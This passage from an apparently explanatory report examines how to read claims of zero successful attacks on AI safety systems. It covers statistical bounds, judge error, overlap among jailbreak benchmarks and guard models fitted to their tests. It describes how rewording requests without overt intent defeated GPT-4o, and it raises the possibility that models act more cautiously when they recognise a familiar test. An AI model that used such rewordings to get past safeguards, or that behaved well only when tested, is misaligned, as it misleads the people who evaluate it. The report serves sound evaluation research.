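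The correction applies to the bound, not to the rate itself. Researchers commonly correct a judge's results with Rogan and Gladen's 1978 formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts to AI judges. With no false alarms, the formula reduces to the reported rate divided by s, so a reported rate of zero stays at zero however bad the judge is. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that carry out transactions, describes this problem in a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. It concludes that someone given a judge's 0% "cannot bound the true rate at all" without independent data, such as human labels.

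Estimating s requires those labels, and the estimate is itself uncertain. Suppose a tester plants ten known harmful answers and the judge finds nine. The estimate of s is 90%, but its one-sided 95% lower limit is about 61%. With that lower limit, the bound for 720 independent attempts rises from 0.42% to 0.69%, and the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to 90% because either limit could be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a value measured on one model can be used for another only if the judge behaves the same way on both. If the judge catches no harmful answers, as happened with some judges in the studies by Bin Safi and by Huang and colleagues, s is 0 and there is no bound.

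### Many attempts at a small chance

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 0.1%, a single try almost always fails, but 1,000 tries have about a 63% chance of at least one success. By the same formula, if the true rate were exactly at the upper bound from an all-zero test, an attacker who made as many independent attempts as the tester would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that reports 0 in 720 has therefore not ruled out a 95% chance of a success in the next 720 attempts.

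Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula they give may not describe attackers who learn from their failures, or requests that differ in difficulty. Clustering can help the defender. If ρ is 1, repeating a failed attack is pointless, so the attacker has to find a different one.

Chance seems to matter on real models, as the 100 repeated answers from Llama 2 suggested. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, ran a much larger version of that test. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. For each request, they first took the one answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests on the first test and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% on the second. For Olmo 3 7B, the strongest of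 the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

As with Llama 2, part of the increase may be judge error. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as broken after 10,000 answers each, even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's figure of 17.9% is far too low for the judge to have erred that often on its answers, but the judge may have made more mistakes on Llama's.

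Rare failures also add up in ordinary use. Angell and colleagues note that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query would produce one a day on average if it answered a million queries a day. By the rule of three, a developer would need three million trials without a failure to show that the rate was below one in a million.

### Estimating failures too rare to appear

Few developers will pay for three million trials, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from fewer. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. They build a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activations, collect its answers, and weight each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. If the altered model was 1,000 times more likely to write an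 answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 answers they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, where plain sampling would usually have found no harmful answers. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. It still relies on a judge, and the researchers tried it only on single-message requests to models that don't reason before answering.

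In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a set of test queries to estimate how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce a harmful output. Each query has some probability of producing that output, even if it has not yet done so. When a model's word probabilities are available, a tester can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for the model to write it. Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so they fit a line to the ten highest and extend it.

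Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing the harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. Under the pattern they found, it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have about a 0.2% chance, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a test with no harmful outputs can still reveal a risk of them when there are more queries.

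When Jones and colleagues forecast the risk among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for spotting a problem early but too rough to certify a low rate. Most of the tests checked for one specified sentence or keyword, but a model could give the same dangerous information in other words. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, though they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

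### Random draws and chosen attacks

Every bound in this section assumes, in some form, that the trials are random draws from the attacks the reader cares about. Miller imagines the test questions as drawn from an infinite "super-population" of questions. That assumption is fairly harmless for an arithmetic test, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random.

If an attack has 10,000 possible wordings, of which one always works and the rest never do, a tester who tries 720 at random will miss the working one about 93% of the time and report an upper bound of 0.42%. The bound is correct, because it applies to the average success rate over all the wordings, which is 0.01%. But an attacker is looking for the wording with the highest success rate, and one who finds it will succeed every time and can post it online for others. Even with perfect random sampling, a result of 0 in 720 is consistent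 with more than 4,000 prompts that always work in a pool of a million.

Real models can be this uneven. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without attempting a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most dangerous rewording. A tester who used only the original wording could have repeated it thousands of times without getting a harmful answer.

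The same reasoning explains how auto mode could stop all 720 attempts in July, and Johann Rehberger's attack could still succeed about 80% of the time in August. Rehberger was looking for an attack that worked, and the bound from the July test does not apply to how often such a search will succeed.

The bound is still useful for rejecting exaggerated claims. Correlated runs and missed successes both raise it, so 3/n is about the lowest bound that a test with n attempts can support without outside evidence. Zero failures in 50 attempts therefore can't by itself show a rate below 1%, and a reader can work this out without knowing anything else about the test.

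Stevenson describes a calculation that veterinarians use to decide how many animals to examine to be confident of detecting a disease at a chosen prevalence. The same calculation can help in planning a test of an AI safety system. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one successful attack, a tester needs 299 independent attempts if the true success rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. If each scenario runs ten times and the correlation between runs of the same scenario (ρ) is 0.5, the tester needs about 1,650 attempts on 165 scenarios instead of 299 independent attempts.

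Some attacks do reach a system more or less at random. People paste in old jailbreaks they found online, and some web pages contain planted instructions aimed at any agent that visits. A company could collect these attacks from its own traffic, test the system on a random sample of them and apply the bound to the following month, provided the people writing the attacks had not changed their methods.

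## When several benchmarks share the same prompts

The third premise is that zeros on several benchmarks are separate pieces of evidence. A second zero adds information only if a system that scored zero on the first benchmark could have failed the second. Suppose a strong system always stops every attack in a benchmark, and a weak one has a one-in-five chance of doing so by luck. The weak system would score zero on three independent benchmarks 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so three zeros are 125 times as likely from the strong system. If the three benchmarks contain the same prompts, the weak system would score three zeros about 20% of the time, so three zeros are only about five times as likely from the strong system, the same as for a single benchmark.

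Most groups of benchmarks fall somewhere between these extremes. The homework tutor that should give hints and never answers can illustrate four kinds of overlap:

- identical text, where two benchmarks both contain "Tell me the answer to question 4";
- near-duplicate wording, where one says "Tell me" and the other says "Give me";
- the same aim in other words, where one asks for the answer and the other asks what to write in the fourth box;
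- the same attack technique around different requests, where both ask for a play in which a teacher reads out an answer, but one answer is about algebra and the other about the French Revolution.

### The AdvBench family

Several popular jailbreak benchmarks draw partly on AdvBench, which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced together with the GCG attack. That paper describes 500 harmful instructions, though later papers count 520. According to Souly and colleagues, a language model wrote the instructions, and 24 of the 520 ask how to make a bomb.

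*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful requests. The 200 "standard" ones are modeled on existing collections, including AdvBench and the requests from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC), a competition. "Modeled on" could mean anything from lightly editing a sentence to sharing its topic. The other 310 requests are of newer kinds that ask for copyrighted text or come with a background document or an image.

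StrongREJECT consists of 313 prompts and a scoring rubric. Souly and colleagues wrote 70% of the prompts and took about 10% from AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, report that 25 prompts, or 8%, came from AdvBench. The difference may come from rounding or from prompts that Souly and colleagues edited.

Borrowed requests are easiest to check in JailbreakBench, because Chao and colleagues included a column that gives the source of each request. Of its 100 harmful requests, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from TDC or HarmBench. If a developer reports no successful attacks on AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, at least 18 of the JailbreakBench requests, and perhaps as many as 45, were already counted in the other two results.

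*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) draws on 3,656 prompts from ten earlier collections, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Nine researchers chose and adapted suitable prompts, and wrote new ones where there were too few. The final benchmark has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics.

| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Known overlap with earlier collections |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | None known |
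| HarmBench | 510 | 200 modeled on AdvBench, TDC and others |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | About 30% from earlier sources, including 25 prompts from AdvBench |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 18 from AdvBench, 27 from TDC or HarmBench |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 26 identical to an earlier prompt, 75 with more than 80% word overlap |

Xie and colleagues cite the low overlap as evidence that much of SORRY-Bench is new. That is fair for the wording, but a request can repeat an earlier prompt's aim in different words, and neither number in the table would include it. The researchers also rewrote every request as an instruction. When the original prompt was a question, this reduces the word overlap but leaves the aim unchanged.

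Benchmarks can also share training data for their judges. Souly and colleagues trained a small version of their judge on about 15,000 responses, about 11,000 of them from HarmBench. Two judges trained on the same responses may miss the same kinds of harmful answer, and two scores of zero successful attacks would then be wrong for the same reason.

### Four measures of overlap

The simplest way to measure overlap is exact match, which asks whether two prompts consist of the same characters. Comparing shared pieces of text is more forgiving. Testers often use Jaccard similarity:

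J(A, B) = pieces in both prompts ÷ distinct pieces in either prompt

The pieces can be single words, as in the SORRY-Bench figures, or sequences of several words or characters.

Embedding similarity tries to capture meaning. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The tester then calculates the cosine of the angle between two lists, a and b:

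cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. Finally, people can read both prompts and decide whether they have the same aim. This is slow, and readers may disagree about how broadly to define an aim.

Three invented prompts show how far these measures can disagree:

- A: "Tell me the answer to question 4 on my homework."
- B: "Don't tell me the answer to question 4 on my homework."
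- C: "What should I write for number four on this worksheet to get full marks?"

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | No |
| Shared three-word sequences (Jaccard) | 8 of 9 (89%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Cosine similarity of word counts | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Human judgment: same aim? | No | Yes |

Exact matching finds no overlap. Comparing three-word sequences marks A and B as near-duplicates, although they contain opposite requests to the tutor, and misses the connection between A and C.

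The cosine row represents each prompt crudely, by counting each word. Prompt A has 10 different words, B has 11, and they share 10, so their similarity is 10 ÷ √(10 × 11), or 0.95. A trained embedding model would probably give A and C a similarity above 0.17, because it would have learned that "homework" and "worksheets" are related. It would probably also rate A and B as very similar, because they differ by a single word.

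Testers need to compare the requests and the attack techniques separately. Suppose a tester puts two unrelated ten-word requests after the same 200-word jailbreak template. The two finished prompts share about 91% of their three-word sequences, so a program would label them near-duplicates. If the tester compares only the original requests, the program will find no overlap and miss the shared template.

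### Repetition within AdvBench

Golchin and Wetter used an embedding model to look for repetition within AdvBench. Over 45% of its prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with another prompt in the set. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, meaning that no other prompt was that similar to them. In an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nearly 94% were unique at the same threshold. HarmBench's standard requests were much less repetitive than AdvBench's prompts, with 16% duplicated at 0.85, compared with only 3.5% of an equally large sample of GSM8K.

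The comparison with GSM8K probably exaggerates the contrast. Two mathematics problems can test the same skill, one with a story about apples and the other with a story about trains, and an embedding model will score them as less similar because their topics differ. AdvBench prompts often start with the same few words, such as a request for a tutorial, which makes even prompts with different aims look alike. Golchin and Wetter chose their embedding model partly to limit this effect, but that choice may not have removed it.

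Mazeika and colleagues counted aims directly, using software and manual checks, and found an even lower figure of 58 distinct harmful behaviors in AdvBench. They note that different phrasings of a request can still be informative, but they regard rephrasing as part of the attack rather than as a new request.

Zero successful attacks on AdvBench is weaker evidence of safety when similar prompts are counted only once. For their own experiments, Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group with a similarity above 0.9, which left 207 prompts. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the true attack success rate for each way of counting, assuming that no attacks succeeded and the judge made no errors.

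| What counts as one trial | Trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 520 | 0.57% |
| Every group of similar prompts | 207 | 1.4% |
| Every distinct aim | 58 | 5.0% |

The bound of 5.0% is too pessimistic because it assumes that a system responds the same way to every prompt with the same aim. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The bound of 0.57% is too optimistic because it treats 24 requests for bomb-making instructions as independent trials.

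*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, applies such a correction to its own test questions. It breaks 200 questions into eight-character pieces and finds 38 redundant at a Jaccard similarity of 0.80, all from one of its four source collections. That leaves 162 questions, so error bars based on all 200 are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. By the same formula, error bars for AdvBench would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.6 if its prompts are counted as 207 groups, or about 3 if they are counted as 58 aims.

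FUSE also compares these questions with 298 prompts from its test of defenses. No pair reaches a similarity of 0.50, so FUSE concludes that the two sets contain different questions. This conclusion goes too far because two prompts can have the same aim and hardly any text in common, as Prompt C shows.

### When the overt wording goes

Benchmarks can also share a style. Golchin and Wetter noticed that AdvBench and HarmBench contain many phrases that make bad intentions obvious, such as "without getting caught", which a real attacker would usually avoid. They had a language model rewrite the requests without the overt wording but with the same aim, and sent both versions to ten AI models, most from 2024 and 2025. They did the same with StrongREJECT, leaving out the 25 prompts it shares with AdvBench and replacing one of the ten models.

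| Benchmark | Prompts | Mean ASR, original | Mean ASR, rewritten | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 0.00% | 81.18% |
| HarmBench (standard) | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 0.50% | 89.00% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 0.00% | 84.03% |

GPT-4o's results on three well-known benchmarks all depended on the wording of the requests, and all three collapsed when the wording changed. The benchmarks had given much the same evidence three times, even though they had little text in common. The original results resemble the claims developers make, and a single success on all three benchmarks, after the removal of many duplicates, would seem to be strong evidence of safety.

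The original results correctly measured how often GPT-4o complied with openly harmful requests, which was almost never. Rewriting the prompts is in effect a jailbreak, and many jailbreaks raise success rates. The experiment shows only that zeros on these three sets, with the prompts unchanged, are weak evidence of how a system handles harmful requests in less obvious language.

The main doubt about the experiment is whether the rewritten requests still ask for the same harm. If the rewriting made them harmless, answering them would be no failure. Golchin and Wetter tried to guard against this by giving the judge a description of each original aim and telling it to rate a response as safer if it served some other aim. For an attack to count as successful, the response also had to contain details of practical use for the original aim. They didn't apply this second test to the original requests,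 so the rewritten ones faced a stricter standard in that respect.

These checks have weaknesses. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the responses, so it may have been too lenient in judging whether its rewrites kept the original aim. It rated between 98% and nearly 100% of the harmful responses as practical, so the practicality test excluded almost nothing. Responses that needed "reasonable adjustments" before use could still pass, and people may disagree about what is reasonable. Golchin and Wetter did compare the judge's ratings with human ones. They have a commercial interest in showing that existing datasets are poor, because they work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI.

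Even so, only very large errors could explain the result. If half of the successes on rewritten requests were false, the mean ASR would still be about 44% on AdvBench and 40% on HarmBench. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, but it is hard to doubt that the ASR rose.

The results also allow another check for redundancy. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) proposes comparing how pairs of test items rank models as well as how similar their text is, because each method finds overlap that the other misses. Comparing rankings works for whole benchmarks too. On the original prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench put the ten models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The benchmarks may be redundant, but unrelated benchmarks would also agree if some models really were safer than others, so a high correlation is only a reason to look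 more closely at the prompts.

### Distinct topics

Other research seems to point the opposite way. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that five safety benchmarks emphasize different harms. The five were AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, a set from the company Gretel, and AILuminate from MLCommons. For example, Gretel's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm.

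Bennion and colleagues pooled the prompts, converted them into embeddings, reduced these to points on a two-dimensional map, and had a program sort the points into groups. Six groups fitted best. To measure how well separated the groups were, they used the silhouette score, which for each prompt is:

s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

In this formula, a is a prompt's average distance to the other prompts in its group, and b is its average distance to the prompts in the nearest other group. The score approaches 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. The average score was 0.470. A prompt with that score is nearly twice as far from the nearest other group as from its own, so the groups are moderately separated.

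This doesn't contradict Golchin and Wetter. None of the five benchmarks belongs to the AdvBench family, and the silhouette score measures the separation between topics, not between benchmarks. If two benchmarks contained the same prompt, both copies would have the same position in the same group. That would slightly reduce the average distance within the group, so copying could improve the score. Bennion and colleagues also warn against using the groups to draw conclusions about individual prompts.

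Their study is more useful for judging coverage. A zero on a benchmark that is mostly about privacy is little evidence about self-harm, so a zero on a second benchmark that concentrates on self-harm adds information. The median prompt had between 55 and 136 characters in three of the benchmarks and over 700 in the other two. A system that handles short, blunt requests well may do worse on long ones, so a second benchmark can also add evidence if its prompts differ in length.

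### The same attack on different requests

Prompts on different topics may still use the same attack. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to a request. They then tested it on several kinds of request, including HarmBench's standard requests and its more specific "contextual" requests, which come with background text.

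| Attack on R2D2 | Standard requests | Contextual requests |
|---|---|---|
| GCG strings computed on other models | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG strings computed on R2D2 itself | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| PAIR (an attacker model refines the prompt) | 57.5% | 67.0% |

A developer who tried only the ready-made GCG strings could have reported zeros on two different sets of requests. Both zeros would have come from the same attacks, and changing the attack raised the success rate above 50% on both sets. New requests can still be worth testing. In the middle row, GCG strings computed on R2D2 itself failed on every standard request but succeeded on about a fifth of the contextual ones.

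Xie and colleagues deliberately rewrote each of their 440 requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, translations and ciphers, which gave 8,800 additional prompts. If none of these prompts succeeded, that would be good evidence about how a system handles changes of style and language, but only for those 440 requests. A developer who reported "no successes in 9,240 prompts" should therefore also say that the prompts were 21 versions each of 440 requests.

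### What an average adds

Benchmarks can also be combined into a single score. On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, which draws on five evaluations. Four are the company's versions of public evaluations: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and tests whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones.

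An average is less affected by chance than a single result, but overlap reduces the benefit, just as correlation between runs of one scenario reduces the effective sample size. A plain average of five equally variable scores has 80% less variance than a single score if the scores are independent, 40% less if the correlation between each pair is 0.5, and no less if it is 1. The index doesn't use a plain average, but the same principle applies to weighted averages.

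Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the benchmarks share. GPT-4o's average attack success rate over AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT was about 0.2% with the original wording and about 85% with the rewritten requests. Adding more benchmarks in the same overt style would have made the 0.2% figure more precise without bringing it closer to 85%.

None of the index's four public evaluations is one of the AdvBench relatives discussed above, so the index avoids that source of overlap. But Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, which its industry partners helped to identify. It left out areas that depend on judgment or context, such as bias, manipulation and data privacy. This is a sensible place to start, since testers can agree on the right answer, but it means that the five evaluations share a selection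 of harms. A high score on all of them is therefore little evidence of how well a system handles the areas left out.

AA-Safety-Adversarial contributes new attacks. If its requests don't come from the four public sets, it contributes new requests as well.

Even when benchmarks share no prompts, a composite score is poor evidence for a claim of zero successful attacks, because good results can hide a bad one. If a system refused every harmful request in four equally weighted tests but only 90% in a fifth, its average would still be 98%. Anyone checking the claim needs the result of each test and the number of distinct requests and attacks it used.

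## How a safety system comes to be fitted to its tests

The fourth premise behind a claim of zero successful attacks is that nobody fitted the system to the benchmarks. Suppose the developer of the homework tutor tries 100 tricks for getting answers out of it, and 12 of them work. The developer adds a rule against each of the 12, repeats the test and reports zero. The tutor may now be better at resisting tricks in general, or it may only resist those 12, and the second score is the same either way. Tuning to the test means any use of a benchmark's content or results in building, adjusting or choosing the system later scored on it. It can happen by at least five routes:

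- **Training on test items.** The training data contains the benchmark's prompts or close copies of them, which is called contamination.
- **Training on the same attack templates.** The training prompts are new, but they use the same tricks as the test or imitate its style.
- **Setting a threshold on the test.** A filter gives each prompt a danger score, and the developer lowers the cutoff for blocking until every attack in the test is blocked.
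- **Choosing a version by its test score.** The developer builds many versions and releases the one that did best.
- **Recognizing a familiar test.** The model behaves more cautiously when a prompt resembles a benchmark it met in training.

A safety system can become fitted to its tests without anyone intending to cheat. Public prompts get into training data along with everything else on the web, training on known attacks is sensible security work, and every filter needs a threshold. A system can also recognize a test without the developer doing anything.

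### One filter, four routes

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a filter for harmful Polish text and are unusually open about how it came to fit its tests. They had included the test prompts from PL-Guard, a public benchmark, in the training data as an ordinary source. A later check found 899 of the benchmark's 900 items there, so they left PL-Guard out of their results. Only one item was new to the filter, so even zero misses on the benchmark would have given an upper bound of 95% on its miss rate.

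The team's main benchmark, Gadzi Język, has 520 prompts derived from AdvBench. None appeared word for word in the training data, but the benchmark still shaped that data. The team noticed that the prompts were commands, such as "Write how...", while most of the training data consisted of statements, so they generated hundreds of harmful commands to train on. After they added 340 new prompts about crime and made other changes, the filter's F1 score for crime rose from 0.675 to 0.985. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

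Training a filter on a style may still improve it more generally. On a separate set of prompts, wrapping harmful requests in role-play or fiction lowered this filter's F1 by 1.9 points and a rival's by 8.7, though the difference between the two was not quite statistically significant. The high score on Gadzi Język can't show how the filter would handle a style its developers had not studied.

Setting the thresholds caused a different problem. Of the 520 prompts in Gadzi Język, 505 are about crime and almost none are harmless, so the benchmark did little to penalize false alarms. The thresholds that scored best on part of the benchmark made the filter flag every safe text as crime. When the team refitted them on data that included safe text, the false alarm rate fell to 5.5%, but the average F1 over the five categories on Gadzi Język also fell, from 0.700 to 0.496.

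If a filter is otherwise finished, setting its one threshold on the test attacks distorts the estimate of missed attacks only slightly. Suppose the developer puts the cutoff just below the lowest danger score among 100 test attacks. The chance that a new attack from the same source scores below that lowest score is 1 in 101, and the 95% upper bound from the rule of three remains valid. But even a useless filter can miss none of the test attacks this way, by refusing too many harmless prompts.

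The team also picked its final version partly by its score on Gadzi Język, and warns that this makes the score too favorable.

Recognition is harder to document. A model trained on large parts of the web has probably read papers that quote AdvBench prompts. It might refuse a request in that familiar style and answer the same request in ordinary words. This could explain why GPT-4o failed on the AdvBench requests that Golchin and Wetter reworded. The failures are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that openly harmful wording is easy to spot whether or not the model has seen it before.

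### The best of 20 versions

Selection can produce a zero by luck alone. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a filter, each of which truly lets through 2% of attacks, and tests them all on 100 prompts. The chance that a given version scores zero is:

0.98^100 ≈ 13%

If the versions fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them scores zero is:

1 − (1 − 0.133)^20 ≈ 94%

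On average, two or three of the 20 versions will let no test prompts through. A developer who releases one of these and reports its result has said nothing false. But that version still lets through 2% of attacks, and it would have an 87% chance of failing at least once on another 100 prompts from the same source.

Versions of a real system share most of their training, so they tend to fail on the same prompts. If all 20 failed on exactly the same ones, the chance that at least one version had zero failures would stay at 13%. The 94% is therefore close to a worst case for 20 equally good versions. Real versions also differ in quality, so a good score is some evidence of a good version.

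A reader who knows how many versions the developer tried can correct for the selection. If k is the number of versions and n the number of prompts, the 95% upper bound becomes:

upper bound = 1 − (0.05 ÷ k)^(1/n) ≈ (3 + ln k) ÷ n

On 100 prompts, the bound rises from 2.95% for one version to 5.8% for 20 and 9.4% for 1,000. The correction holds however similar the versions are, and it grows slowly with the number of versions. But the formula assumes that the developer chose all the versions before seeing any results.

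### Learning from earlier scores

Developers usually look at one result before they build the next version. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of a holdout set, which is data reserved for testing. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading this can be, using data that contains no pattern. Its experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random yes-or-no label, so no method can predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy.

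In one simulation, an analyst looked for measurements that seemed related to the label in the training data, kept those that also seemed related in the holdout data, and combined the 500 strongest into a predictor. The predictor was right on over 63% of the holdout examples but could do no better than chance on fresh data. The analyst hadn't trained it on the holdout set in the usual sense, and had only used that set to check which measurements held up. But each measurement that passed the check matched the holdout labels slightly by chance, and combining 500 of them added those chance matches together.

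Dwork and colleagues propose restricting what the analyst can learn. Under their method, Thresholdout, the analyst submits a question and a program compares the answers from the training data and the holdout data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout answer with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, the method prevented the false result.

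Reasoning from a related method puts an upper bound on the chance that a safety test misleads. If everything a developer has learned from a test fits into b bits, the developer can have arrived at no more than 2^b different systems, and the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^b times what it would be for a single fixed system. Ten pass-or-fail answers can raise a one-in-a-million chance to roughly one in a thousand. If the developer learns only "not yet zero" after each failed attempt and stops at the first zero, only one history is possible at each step, so the correction with ln k still applies even though the developer built each version after hearing about the last.

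Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply similar reasoning to machine-learning competitions, where teams submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They first show how a team can exploit such a leaderboard. The team submits many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that happen to score above half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The combined answers score better than chance on the leaderboard's questions but no better than chance on any others. This false gain can grow with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of leaderboard questions, so a hundred times as many submissions can make it ten times as large.

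The Ladder is a scoring rule that prevents a system from being fitted to its tests. It reports a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With k submissions and n test prompts, this keeps the error on the order of (log k ÷ n)^(1/3) or less, which hardly grows with the number of submissions. One variant sets the margin by a statistical test. On 100 prompts, a drop from one failure to none would not count as an improvement under that variant.

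Neither method covers the usual practice in safety work, where the developer of a filter sees the prompts that got through as well as the score. The developer can write a rule for each of those prompts and block them all on the second run, like the tutor's developer with the 12 tricks. No correction based on the number of versions can account for this.

### From 91.0% to 33.8%

If safety systems are commonly fitted to their tests, they should do much worse on new prompts than on public ones. Young (2025) reports such a drop in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The study tested ten guard models, which label prompts as safe or unsafe, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a request as academic research or company business.

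The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, labeled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Accuracy fell by just 6.5 points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts, but notes in the study's limitations that the gap can't prove it.

Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a model that seldom flags anything would score much better on the public set. Young also gives each model's overall accuracy on harmful prompts, which is enough to estimate how many it flagged in each set. The ranges below allow for any result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

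| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

The losses for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain after this correction. LlamaGuard's reported loss of 26 points almost disappears, because LlamaGuard missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and misclassified a third of the harmless ones, so its small loss is weak evidence in its favor.

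The new prompts also differ in kind. In one of Young's sample attacks, a user asks how an organization would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. In another, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A guard model that lets these through may just be applying a different definition of harm. The people who labeled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but the models' developers might not have agreed with them. Young also acknowledges that the new prompts may lean toward styles of attack that seemed likely to work.

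*GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on requests from JailbreakBench. The paper calls this evidence of memorization. But the JailbreakBench requests are plain requests for harmful content with no jailbreak added, so a detector built to spot manipulative wording might flag none of them even if it had memorized nothing.

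### A matched comparison

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide the difference between an old and a new test score into three parts:

difference = fitting to the old test + difference between the two kinds of material + luck in drawing the new sample

Qwen3Guard's fall on 145 prompts is too large to be due to luck. To separate the other two parts, a tester has to make the new prompts as similar as possible to the old ones. The tester would write them by the same procedure, with the same topics, tone, length, attack templates and share of harmless requests, and have the same people label both sets without knowing which was which.

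Some difference in difficulty would probably remain, so the tester also needs a control, such as a guard model trained before the old prompts existed. Suppose the control catches 80% of the old prompts and 74% of the new ones, while the suspect model catches 99% and 78%. The new prompts seem to be about 6 points harder, so fitting would account for the other 15 points of the suspect model's 21-point drop. This subtraction assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' catch rates equally, so the control should be about as capable as the suspect model. Young's study has no such control.

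A developer can run a cleaner experiment by training the same system twice, once without the suspect data. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for AI agents, reports a similar experiment. Some tool descriptions in the model's training data resembled those in its benchmarks. The model did not get systematically worse when retrained without the examples that used the most similar tools, so that overlap probably didn't explain its results.

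### Image classifiers after ten years of reuse

The best evidence on repeated test use comes from image classification and is reassuring. Researchers had tuned models on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built new versions of both by repeating the original procedures, including the image sources and labeling instructions. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new version of CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower on the new version of ImageNet.

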